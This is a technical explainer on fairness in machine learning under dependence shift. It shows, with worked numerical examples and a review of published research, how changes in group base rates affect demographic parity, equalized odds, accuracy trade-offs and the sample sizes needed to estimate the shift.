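# Fairness under dependence shift: adjusting the correlation between sensitive attributes and labels before training

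## What dependence shift is

Dependence shift is a change in the statistical link between a sensitive attribute and a label, from the data used to train a classifier to the population it is later used on. A sensitive attribute, written z, is a characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups a fairness test compares. The label, written y, is the recorded outcome the classifier learns to predict, such as whether a person earns a high income or has a certain disease. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, observe that most fair-training methods assume the training and deployment data have the same distribution. In practice the two distributions often differ, and a classifier that was fair on its training data can become unfair once the link between group and label has changed.

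Take a population with two groups of equal size. In the training data, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have a positive label. In the deployment population the figures are 50% and 30%. The share of a group with a positive label, P(y=1 | z), is that group's base rate, and the distance between the two is the base-rate gap, c = P(y=1 | z=1) − P(y=1 | z=0). Here c falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Since each group makes up half of the population, the four combinations of label and group have these shares:

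| | Training, z=1 | Training, z=0 | Deployment, z=1 | Deployment, z=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y=1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| y=0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Base rate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, ρ, condenses the same four cells into one number between −1 and 1. For two yes-or-no variables the formula is

ρ = [P(y=1, z=1) P(y=0, z=0) − P(y=1, z=0) P(y=0, z=1)] / √[P(y=1) P(y=0) P(z=1) P(z=0)].

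For the training population, ρ is (0.30 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.20) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.10 / 0.245, or 0.408. In deployment, the numerator drops to 0.05 and the denominator stays the same, so ρ is 0.204. Both measures halve. In both populations, 40% of people have a positive label and each group makes up half the total, so an analyst who compared only overall label rates and group sizes would find no difference.

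### Fairness criteria and where to intervene

Group fairness criteria compare a classifier's predictions, ŷ, across the values of z. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) sets out the three most common ones.

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, P(ŷ=1 | z=1) = P(ŷ=1 | z=0), whatever the base rates are.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people with a positive label, the classifier must mark the same share positive in each group, and likewise among people with a negative label. In symbols, P(ŷ=1 | y, z=1) = P(ŷ=1 | y, z=0) for both values of y.
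- Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group: P(y=1 | ŷ=1, z=1) = P(y=1 | ŷ=1, z=0).

A classifier that never errs meets equalized odds and predictive parity in both populations. But its rate of positive predictions in each group equals that group's base rate, so it misses demographic parity by c, which is 0.4 in training and 0.2 in deployment. It could reach demographic parity only by misclassifying some people, and a wider base-rate gap would require more errors.

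Developers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing reweights or resamples the training data before training. In-processing adds a fairness constraint or penalty to the training. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's scores or decision thresholds without changing the model, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

### The formal definition and its neighbours

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 survey by Shao, Li and colleagues, defines dependence shift as a change in either P(y | z) while P(z) stays the same, or P(z | y) while P(y) stays the same. The running example meets the first condition because its base rates change while each group remains half of the population. It also meets the second, since group 1's share of the positive labels falls from 75% in training (0.30 out of 0.40) to 62.5% in deployment, while the overall rate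 of positive labels stays at 0.4.

The survey sets this beside four other kinds of shift, where x stands for the features that the classifier takes as input:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(x) | Photographs in training, artworks in deployment |
| Label | P(y) | A disease becomes more common overall |
| Concept | P(y∣x) | The same applicant record now carries a higher risk of default |
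| Demographic | P(z) | A group grows from 10% to 30% of the population |
| Dependence | P(y∣z) with P(z) fixed, or P(z∣y) with P(y) fixed | Base rates move from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3 |

Demographic shift is the easiest of these to mistake for dependence shift, because both involve the sensitive attribute. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) gives the example of a system trained on people in one city and used to make predictions about people in another. The figures in the table come from a hypothetical example in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026), in which a health risk model is trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where it makes up 30%. In Asiaee and Aryan's formal version, the distribution within each group, P(x, y | z), stays the same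 and only the proportions of the groups change.

That difference matters for demographic parity, which holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) expresses the overall rate of positive predictions as r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the rates in the two groups and π is the share of group 1. Changing π changes the overall rate unless r₁ and r₀ are equal, but it doesn't change the gap r₁ − r₀. A dependence shift can change r₁ and r₀, so it can create a gap where there was none.

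The types of shift in the table can overlap. If the features reveal a person's group, as a chest X-ray often reveals sex, then a change in the groups' base rates generally also changes the probability of a positive label given the features, which makes the dependence shift a concept shift too. Different shifts can also occur together. *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of kitchen pictures labelled "cooking" or "not cooking". Most of the men in the training photographs are not cooking, while most of the men in the deployment artworks are, so both the image style and the link between sex and label change.

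The term "subpopulation shift" has more than one meaning. Roh and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution of label and group, which would include dependence shift. Asiaee and Aryan, in *Fix Representation*, use it for changes in group sizes alone.

The survey's definition places no condition on features. Much of the theory adds the stable features assumption, which says that P(x | y, z), the distribution of features given label and group, is the same in training and deployment. People with the disease in group 1 have the same distribution of features as before, and only their number has changed. Asiaee and Aryan include this assumption in their definition of group-conditional prior probability shift, which also allows group sizes to change. They prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds before such a shift still satisfies it afterward, while one that satisfies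 demographic parity may not.

### When the two measures disagree

Roh and colleagues define a correlation shift, their name for dependence shift, as any change in ρ. They also prove that ρ is proportional to c as long as the group sizes and the overall label rate stay fixed. Rewriting the formula for ρ shows where that condition comes from:

ρ = c × √[P(z=1) P(z=0) / (P(y=1) P(y=0))].

If the totals change, the square root changes too, so ρ can change while c stays the same. Suppose group 1 shrinks to a tenth of the population while the base rates stay at 0.6 and 0.2. The gap c is still 0.4, but the overall label rate falls to 0.24 and ρ falls from 0.41 to 0.28. This is a correlation shift by Roh's definition but not a dependence shift by the survey's, because the base rates have stayed the same and P(y) has changed. It counts instead as both a demographic shift, because the group sizes have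 changed, and a label shift, because the overall label rate has fallen.

If the groups stay equal in size and both base rates fall by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.05, c again stays at 0.4, while ρ rises to 0.46. This time the survey's first condition applies, because P(y | z) has changed with P(z) fixed, even though the difference between the base rates is the same as before. A change in group sizes alone satisfies the second condition even when the two groups have identical base rates, in which case group and label are unrelated both before and after the change.

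The base-rate gap c is the better measure of the link for most purposes here, since it doesn't depend on group sizes and is easy to interpret. It doesn't describe the link fully, because base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same c as base rates of 0.45 and 0.05. For moderate changes, the choice between c and ρ matters little. Roh and colleagues let the overall label rate and the share of group 1 each move by up to 0.1 in their experiments, which keeps the ratio of ρ to c between 0.98 and 1.09 in the running example.

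### Where the idea came from

In fairness research, the name "correlation shift" comes from Roh, Lee, Whang and Suh. They wrote in their February 2023 preprint that they would "introduce" the notion, but changed the verb to "utilize" in the abstract of the version published that July. "Utilize" is more accurate, because Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, had already analysed "shifts in dependence", in which P(z | y) changes and P(y) does not, the second of the survey's two conditions. Their example was detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and their reference point was an idealized population in which pneumonia patients and healthy patients are equally likely to be female.

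*Beyond Invariance* (2022) identified the same problem for accuracy. A network can learn to recognise a patient's demographic group instead of the disease, and it then does worse in a population where group and disease are correlated differently. Roh and colleagues added an analysis of how the correlation limits training under a fairness constraint, and a way to adjust the training data beforehand. Zhao and colleagues called the change in correlation "dependence shift", with a footnote equating the term with "correlation shift". The survey, which shares two authors with Zhao's paper, kept the name "dependence shift" and credited Roh. Outside fairness, researchers on out-of-distribution generalization use "correlation shift" more broadly, for a change in the correlation between labels and any kind of feature.

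"Decoupling" also has two meanings. It can mean reweighting or resampling the training data until group membership predicts the label less well. Roh and colleagues use it to mean splitting the work between pre-processing, which adjusts the correlation in the data, and in-processing, which then deals with the unfairness that remains. In the running example, complete decoupling in the first sense would reduce c to 0, whereas Roh's pre-processing would aim for the deployment value of 0.2. If the link between group and label were stronger in deployment than in training, Roh's pre-processing would strengthen it in the training data.

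### Why the link changes

In the running example, the base rate of group 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.5. At least three histories could have produced that fall.

The outcomes themselves may have changed, so that fewer people in group 1 now have the disease. Asiaee and Aryan describe the reverse case, in which a hospital trained a model on 2019 data, and by 2023 environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one group and left the other unchanged. The stable features assumption is most plausible here, because a change in exposure can change how many people fall ill without changing what the illness looks like.

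A second possibility is that the way labels are recorded has changed. If clinicians at the deployment site miss one in six cases in group 1, a real rate of 0.6 appears in the records as 0.5. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) identifies differences in diagnostic practices between hospitals as one source of such gaps. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a more recent source, in which a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report. Such errors break the stable features assumption. In the example above, a fifth of the people in group 1 recorded as "healthy" are in fact ill, and their scans show signs of illness.

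Finally, the training data may include a different selection of people. Suppose the true base rate of group 1 was 0.5, but a third of its healthy members never reached the clinic that supplied the training data. The base rate in the training data is then 0.6. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a skin-lesion dataset that contains only patients with access to a dermatology clinic. If access differs by race, the link between race and disease in the dataset partly reflects who could get an appointment. If selection depends only on group and diagnosis, P(x | y, z) stays the same. But if one group reaches the clinic only with advanced lesions, its positive cases will look different too.

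The four-cell table is the same in all three histories. Jones and colleagues argue that sources of bias which look identical in the data can need quite different remedies, and that choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose. They suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the link would still be there. A link caused by unequal access to a clinic should disappear in that setting. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, because age is a real risk factor, and a method that forced a model to ignore it would make the diagnoses worse.

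## How a changed link makes a fair model unfair

A classifier can become unfair when the population changes, even if the classifier itself does not. Suppose developers train a classifier, freeze it and use it on a population with different base rates. Under the stable features assumption, people with the same group and label have the same distribution of features as before, so the classifier marks the same share of them positive. Each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) therefore stay the same. But the mix of positive and negative cases within groups has changed, so any fairness measure that averages over that mix can change too.

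### A fixed classifier in a changed population

The rate at which a group receives positive predictions, r, depends on its base rate, b. A share b of the group has a positive label, and the classifier marks those people positive at the rate TPR. It marks the rest positive at the rate FPR. Asiaee and Aryan accordingly write

r = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR = FPR + b × (TPR − FPR).

The rate of positive predictions, r, changes linearly with the base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. This slope is steeper for a classifier that separates positive from negative cases well, so a change in the base rate affects its r more.

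Take a classifier that satisfies demographic parity in the training population of the running example:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Positive rate in training | 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.44 | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.44 |
| Positive rate in deployment | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.3875 | 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.325 = 0.4975 |

This classifier reaches parity in training by being stricter with group 1. It misses 35% of the positive cases in that group, against 10% in group 0, which offsets a base-rate gap of 0.4. In deployment the gap is only 0.2, so the same strictness overcompensates. A perfectly accurate classifier would give group 1 a higher rate of positive predictions than group 0, but this one gives it a rate 11 percentage points lower. Overall accuracy rises from 73% to about 75%, so a team that monitored only accuracy would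 not notice the problem.

Equalized odds behaves differently because it compares only TPRs and FPRs, which haven't changed. The same holds for equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only equal TPRs. The classifier in the table violates equalized odds by 0.25 on TPR and 0.20 on FPR in both populations. A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups satisfies it in both populations, but its positive rates change from 0.56 and 0.32 in training to 0.50 and 0.38 in deployment. Whenever equalized odds holds, the parity gap is c × (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.24 in training and 0.12 in deployment.

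Predictive parity also drifts. The share of positive predictions that are correct is b × TPR / r, and the formula is easiest to read in odds:

odds that a positive prediction is correct = b / (1 − b) × TPR / FPR.

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 in both groups, with an FPR of 0.30 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 0. In training, 80% of its positive predictions are correct in each group. When the base rates change in deployment, the figures become 73% for group 1 and 87% for group 0, so positive predictions are no longer equally reliable. Asiaee and Aryan point out that this measure changes nonlinearly with the base rate, and that a small change in base rates can have a large effect when the FPR is high or the base rate is near 0 or 1.

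### Can parity survive a change in base rates?

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that an informative classifier generally can't satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. Write Δ for TPR − FPR in a group, and let the base rates move from b₁ and b₀ to b₁′ and b₀′. Parity requires equal positive rates both before and after, so the positive rates of the two groups must have changed by the same amount:

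(b₁′ − b₁) × Δ₁ = (b₀′ − b₀) × Δ₀.

If Δ is zero in both groups, the classifier ignores the label and parity survives trivially. Otherwise, when both base rates have changed, the changes must satisfy

(b₀′ − b₀) / (b₁′ − b₁) = Δ₁ / Δ₀.

(If only one group's base rate changes, parity survives only when the classifier is uninformative in that group.)

For the classifier in the table, Δ₁ is 0.525 and Δ₀ is 0.575, so the required ratio is about 0.91. If group 1's base rate falls by 0.10, group 0's would have to fall by 0.091. In the running example, group 0's base rate rises by 0.10 instead.

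The sign of that ratio matters more than its size. If a classifier does better than chance in both groups, Δ is positive in each, so parity can still hold only if both base rates move in the same direction. But when group sizes and the overall label rate stay fixed, as in the running example, one base rate can rise only if the other falls. A pure change in the link therefore always breaks demographic parity for such a classifier.

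The ratio in Asiaee and Aryan's theorem is the condition to use when checking whether parity survives a change in base rates. They also remark informally that parity survives when both base rates change by the same proportion, but their theorem doesn't support this. If both base rates in the running example halve, to 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier in the table gives positive predictions to 28% of group 1 and 38% of group 0.

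They prove a similar result for predictive parity, except when base-rate changes satisfy a "nonlinear constraint" that they don't specify. The odds formula above shows that a classifier with predictive parity in training keeps it only when the odds of a positive label, b / (1 − b), change by the same factor in both groups. A disease whose odds doubled in both groups would meet this condition. The running example doesn't meet it, because the odds fall by a third in group 1, from 1.5 to 1, and rise by about 70% in group 0.

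To check the theory, Asiaee and Aryan generated synthetic data with two normally distributed features. They trained with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two groups, then varied the deployment rates from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized-odds gap (the difference in TPR plus the difference in FPR) stayed near 0.03 throughout. The parity gap was near zero when the groups' base rates matched and rose above 0.2 at the largest shift, close to what the formula predicted from the training data. This agreement confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how often the stable features assumption holds, because they built the data to satisfy it.

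Their tests on Adult, a dataset of US census records, used sex as the sensitive attribute and high income as the label. They resampled the data to produce three sets of deployment base rates. An unadjusted model had a parity gap of 0.216 when the base rates were 0.08 and 0.45, 0.189 when they were 0.15 and 0.40, and 0.149 when they were 0.20 and 0.25. In the last case, the 0.05 difference in base rates can account for at most 0.05 of the gap, so at least two-thirds of it came from unequal TPRs and FPRs and would remain if the base rates were equal.

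### What happens when the assumption fails

The guarantee for equalized odds depends on the stable features assumption, and a change in how clinicians record labels can reverse the pattern. The classifier in the earlier example has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. If the base rate of group 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.5 only because clinicians miss one in six cases, the patients haven't changed. The classifier still marks 56% of them positive, so group 1 contributes as much to the parity gap as before.

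The measured error rates do change, because a fifth of the "healthy" people in group 1 are really ill. If these missed cases resemble the other ill patients, the classifier marks 80% of them positive, and each of those counts as a false positive in the records. The measured FPR for group 1 rises to 0.32, while group 0's stays at 0.20. An auditor would conclude that the classifier no longer satisfies equalized odds, although it still does when judged against true diagnoses. Demographic parity stays stable this time.

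### The cost of training against a stronger link

A change in the link also affects how much accuracy a classifier loses under a fairness constraint. Roh and colleagues argue that a stronger correlation between group and label worsens the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. If the correlation is weaker in deployment, a classifier trained to satisfy demographic parity on strongly correlated data has therefore given up more accuracy than necessary.

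Suppose, for example, that a classifier's only inputs are a person's group and the result of a medical test, which is positive for 75% of ill people and 25% of healthy people in both groups. A positive test triples the odds of illness. For group 1 in training, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, so the most accurate classifier uses the test result as its prediction. For group 0, they rise from 0.25 to only 0.75, so even a person who tests positive is probably healthy, and the classifier marks everyone in the group negative. Its overall error rate is 22.5%.

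This classifier violates demographic parity. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity follows the test in group 0 and rejects, at random, about 36% of the people in group 1 who test positive. Both groups then have a positive rate of 0.35, and the error rate rises to 31.4%. In the deployment population, where c is 0.2, the most accurate classifier follows the test in both groups and has an error rate of 25%. Satisfying parity requires rejecting only 20% of the people in group 1 who test positive, which raises the error rate to 27.5%. With the same test, parity reduces accuracy by 8.9 percentage points when c is 0.4 and by 2.5 points when c is 0.2.

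In deployment, the classifier trained for parity on the old data errs 29.5% of the time and gives positive predictions to 32% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Training with the deployment base rates would have produced a lower error rate and exact parity. Roh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated a wide range of classifiers on two synthetic datasets, one with a high correlation and one with a low correlation. The low-correlation data allowed better combinations of accuracy and fairness. When applied to the low-correlation data, the best classifiers from the high-correlation data performed worse than the best classifiers available for it.

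### How general is the trade-off?

Roh and colleagues derive their claim from Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*. Menon and Williamson compare two probabilities for each set of features x: the probability η(x) that the label is positive, and the probability η̄(x) that the person belongs to group 1. They show that the best classifier under a penalty for violating parity predicts a positive label when

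η(x) − t − λ × (η̄(x) − t̄) > 0.

Here t and t̄ are thresholds that reflect how serious different errors are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the rule is η(x) > t. With a positive λ, a person whose features suggest membership of group 1 needs a higher η(x) to receive a positive prediction. The resulting loss in performance is the average of |η(x) − t| over everyone, counted as zero for people whose decisions the penalty doesn't change, so reversing a confident prediction reduces performance more than reversing a borderline one.

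Menon and Williamson also show that a fairness requirement does not reduce performance if the best unconstrained classifier already meets it. That classifier is already quite fair when the features that predict the label carry little information about the group. When the probabilities of the label and the group rise and fall together, which they call alignment, less fairness is possible without losing performance.

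Roh and colleagues measure alignment more simply, as P(y=1 | z=1) + P(y=0 | z=0), which equals 1 + c. Unlike Menon and Williamson's measure, this leaves out how much the features reveal about the label and group. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.6 and 0.2. If the features carry no information about either label or group, the best classifier marks everyone negative, errs 40% of the time and satisfies parity without losing accuracy. If the features reveal both perfectly, the best classifier makes no errors, and requiring parity lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. Since the base-rate gap c is 0.4 in both cases, it doesn't determine the trade-off by itself. Roh and colleagues' result is therefore better read as describing what happens to c when the features stay equally informative.

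*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves more directly that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least |c|. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its positive rate. For example, if a group has a base rate of 0.6 and a positive rate of 0.4, the classifier must have misclassified at least 20% of it. Parity gives both groups the same positive rate, r, so the two error rates add up to at least |b₁ − r| + |b₀ − r|, which can't be smaller than |b₁ − b₀|.

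In the running example, the sum of the error rates is at least 0.4 in training and 0.2 in deployment. With equal groups, accuracy under parity can't exceed 80% in training or 90% in deployment, however good the features are. By the same argument, allowing a parity gap of ε lowers the minimum sum by ε. The bound doesn't limit how unevenly the errors are split between the groups. If one group makes up a tenth of the population and c is 0.4, a classifier could satisfy parity with an overall accuracy of 96% while misclassifying 40% of the smaller group.

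None of this carries over directly to equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are, so c sets no upper limit on accuracy, as Roh and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, however, a higher correlation also worsened the trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. The medical test example suggests why. In training, the most accurate classifier never predicts illness in group 0, so its TPR is 0 there and 0.75 in the other group. Under equalized odds, it has to follow the test in both groups, which raises the error rate from 22.5% to 25%. In deployment, the most accurate classifier already follows the test in both groups, so equalized odds does not reduce accuracy. When features are imperfect, a large base-rate gap can make it more accurate to treat the same evidence differently in each group, which equalized odds does not allow.

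### Satisfying two criteria at once

The base-rate gap limits a classifier more tightly when developers want both demographic parity and equalized odds. Roh and colleagues consider a classifier that satisfies both within a tolerance ε. The positive rates of the two groups then differ by at most ε, and so do their TPRs and their FPRs. They prove that in each group

|c| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε.

The bound follows from the formula for the positive rate. Subtracting the rate of group 0 from that of group 1 and rearranging gives

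r₁ − r₀ = b₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − b₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₀) + c × (TPR₀ − FPR₀).

Demographic parity limits the left side to at most ε in absolute value. The first two terms on the right are a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR, so equalized odds limits their sum to ε too. The remaining term is therefore at most 2ε in absolute value. Swapping the groups gives the same bound for group 1.

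With ε = 0.05, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.25 when c is 0.4, and at most 0.5 when c is 0.2. A classifier at the lower limit might label 60% of positive cases and 35% of negative cases as positive, which is poor for most purposes. At the higher limit, the figures might be 75% and 25%, as for the medical test. Roh and colleagues treat TPR − FPR as a stand-in for accuracy, but a classifier that labels everyone negative has a difference of zero and still classifies 60% of the people in the running example correctly.

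If ε is 0, either the base rates are equal or the classifier's TPR equals its FPR, so its predictions carry no information about the label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, noted the same conflict for risk scores. When base rates differ, the two groups cannot have the same average score overall and also the same average scores among positive cases and among negative cases.

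The effect of a shift depends on its direction. Suppose developers train a classifier to the limit of 0.25 with c at 0.4, and the link then weakens, reducing c to 0.2. The classifier can still satisfy both criteria, but it is much less informative than it could be, since a difference of 0.5 is now possible. If the link instead strengthens, raising c from 0.2 to 0.4, a classifier with a difference of 0.5 violates demographic parity. Its parity gap can rise from 0.05 to 0.15 while its equalized-odds gap stays the same. When developers impose demographic parity alone, a weakening link can leave the classifier both unfair and less accurate than it could be, as the medical test showed.

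### When a fairness constraint is enough

Under some shifts, enforcing the fairness constraint is enough to get the best classifier for the deployment population, without adjusting the data. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) work out when this happens. They describe a classifier by its average loss, or risk, in each subgroup. If every error counts equally, the risk is the error rate. The overall risk is the average of the subgroup risks, weighted by each subgroup's share of the population. In their setting, a shift changes these shares but not the risk in each subgroup.

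For a constraint that acts within each label, such as equalized odds, the subgroups are the four combinations of label and group. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The set of achievable risks is convex. Allowing classifiers to randomize is enough to guarantee this.
- Every classifier has the same risk in each subgroup in training and deployment. The stable features assumption implies this.
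- The best unconstrained classifier for the deployment population already satisfies the fairness constraint.

Under these assumptions, training under the constraint finds the best classifier for deployment if and only if that classifier has the lowest training risk among all classifiers that satisfy the constraint. Maity and colleagues express this condition geometrically by splitting the difference between the training and deployment subgroup shares into two parts. The constraint cancels the first part, whatever its size. The second part must be small enough not to change which classifier is best.

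For equalized odds, there is a simple sufficient condition: the overall label rate must be the same in training and deployment. Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the overall error rate is

P(y=1) × (1 − TPR) + P(y=0) × FPR.

The formula no longer contains the base rates of the individual groups. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore has the same overall error rate in both populations, however much the link changes, as long as P(y=1) stays the same.

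The medical test meets all the conditions. The best classifier in deployment follows the test in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. The overall label rate is 40% in both populations. Training under equalized odds finds this classifier from the training data, while training without a constraint produces the classifier that marks everyone in group 0 negative. The top row of the table below gives the error rates of both classifiers in deployment, and each of the other rows covers a case where one condition fails.

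| Base rates in training (group 1, group 0) | Base rates in deployment (group 1, group 0) | Deployment error without constraint | Deployment error with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 27.5% | 25% |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 22.5% | 25% |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 | 27.5% | 40% |

In the middle row, nothing has shifted. The best deployment classifier treats the groups differently, so it violates equalized odds. Enforcing equalized odds can therefore only make the predictions less accurate. Developers may still want it for its own sake, but they can't justify it as a way to recover lost accuracy.

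The bottom row is more surprising, because imposing equalized odds in training raises the deployment error from 27.5% to 40% even though the best deployment classifier satisfies equalized odds. Only 20% of the training labels are positive, so marking everyone negative gives a training error of 20%. Following the test in both groups would give 25%, so the constrained classifier marks everyone negative. Without the constraint, it would have followed the test in group 1. Maity and colleagues give a geometric counterexample that also shows that a fairness constraint in training may not help even when the best deployment classifier is fair.

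The overall label rate doesn't have to match exactly. The classifier that follows the test is the best one under equalized odds whenever between 25% and 75% of labels are positive, so training on any population in that range would produce it. A more accurate test would widen the range.

Maity and colleagues also analyse constraints that equalize the overall error rates of two groups when only the group sizes change between training and deployment. Suppose an unconstrained classifier errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while a constrained one errs on 18% of each. The constrained classifier has the lower overall error rate only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the deployment population. If the minority remains below 40% of that population, the constraint reduces the minority's error rate but raises the overall error rate.

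Their experiments support the theory, though they test a changed link less directly than the paper's title might suggest. In their simulation, one group supplied as little as 2% of the training data but half of the deployment data. Training under equalized odds gave nearly constant accuracy in deployment and consistently beat training without a tight constraint. However, half of each group had a positive label throughout, so c was zero in both populations and only the group sizes changed.

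The researchers then used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the label is reoffending. They defined four groups by sex and race and built a deployment set with equal representation of each group and the same overall label rate. Across 100 random splits, equalized odds raised average accuracy on this set from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on test data that resembled the training data. On Adult, it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.2% on the deployment set and lowered it by the same amount on unshifted data. Because the researchers constructed these deployment sets to fit the theorem, the results show that the constraint can help when the conditions roughly hold, but not how often real populations meet those conditions.

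Other fairness constraints can handle other kinds of bias. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study training data in which positive cases from one group are missing or have negative labels. They prove that equal opportunity still leads to the best classifier for the true population, provided that the labels aren't too noisy and the other group is large enough. Equalized odds and demographic parity don't do this under such broad conditions. Missing positive cases lower the overall label rate, which violates the simple condition for equalized odds. This does little harm in the medical example. If half of the positive cases in group 0 disappeared from a sample of the deployment population, the overall label rate would fall from 40% to about 35%, well within the range where equalized odds leads to the right classifier. Unlike missing cases, mislabelled cases also break the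 stable features assumption.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result and identifies a reason that recovery is possible. In its model, bias changes the estimated probability of a positive label but preserves how people within each group rank by their true probability. The best classifier under equal opportunity on the biased data is therefore equivalent to applying a separate threshold to each group's true probabilities. Under the stable features assumption, a change in base rates also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. The ranking that a model learned for each group stays valid but the thresholds go out of date, so Asiaee and Aryan propose correcting the thresholds after training.

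## Measuring the link in the deployment population

Before developers can correct for a changed link, they have to estimate how strong it is in the deployment population. Roh and colleagues assume that developers have the full training data and a small deployment sample with each person's label and group. The sample doesn't need to include features, because developers make the estimate by counting the people with each combination of label and group.

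Suppose a team collects 1,000 labelled records from the deployment population of the running example, 500 from each group, and finds 250 positive labels in group 1 and 150 in group 0. The estimated base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the estimate of c, written ĉ, is 0.2, compared with 0.4 in training. The team should record both base rates as well as ĉ, since both rates can rise or fall by the same amount without changing c.

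The February 2023 preprint by Roh and colleagues contains an error at this step. Their theorem defines ĉ as the difference between the two estimated base rates, but their pseudocode first divides each base rate by the group's share of the sample. In the running example, this gives 0.5/0.5 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. That happens to equal the training value, so a team that followed the pseudocode could conclude that nothing had changed. The error is probably a slip in notation, because the formula would be correct with the joint shares P(y=1, z) in the numerators. Implementations should use the theorem's definition.

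### How many labelled records are enough?

Roh and colleagues prove that ĉ lies within ε of the true c with probability at least 1 − δ if each group has

n ≥ 2 ln(4/δ) / ε²

labelled records. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of independent values between 0 and 1 strays far from its true mean. In each group, the estimated base rate misses by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/2), and the required sample size brings this down to δ/2. If both base rates are within ε/2 of the truth, their difference is within ε.

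For a margin of ±0.1 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 2 ln(80) / 0.01 = 876.4, which rounds up to 877 people per group. The preprint rounds down to 876. Halving the margin to ±0.05 quadruples the requirement to 3,506 per group.

These numbers are higher than most teams need. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any base rates and any sample size, and the proof also allows for the two groups' errors reaching their limits in opposite directions at once. The ordinary normal approximation uses the estimated base rates instead, with a margin of

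q × √[b₁(1 − b₁)/n₁ + b₀(1 − b₀)/n₀],

where q is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, it requires about a fifth as many records:

| Margin at 95% confidence | People per group, Hoeffding | People per group, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 877 | 177 |
| ±0.05 | 3,506 | 707 |
| ±0.02 | 21,911 | 4,418 |

The choice of interval can determine whether a team acts. With 500 records per group and 90% confidence, Hoeffding gives a margin of about ±0.12 and the normal approximation about ±0.05. In the running example, the intervals are 0.08 to 0.32 and 0.15 to 0.25, and both exclude the training value of 0.4. If the link had weakened only to 0.3, the Hoeffding interval would be 0.18 to 0.42, which includes 0.4, so the team would have no measured reason to change its data. The normal interval would be 0.25 to 0.35, which still excludes 0.4.

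A wider interval also leads to a smaller correction, because Roh's optimization makes the smallest change to the training data that brings c inside the interval. If c starts at 0.4, the optimization would stop at 0.32 with the Hoeffding interval and 0.25 with the normal one, although the best estimate is 0.2. For samples of several hundred people per group and labels that aren't rare, the normal approximation is better.

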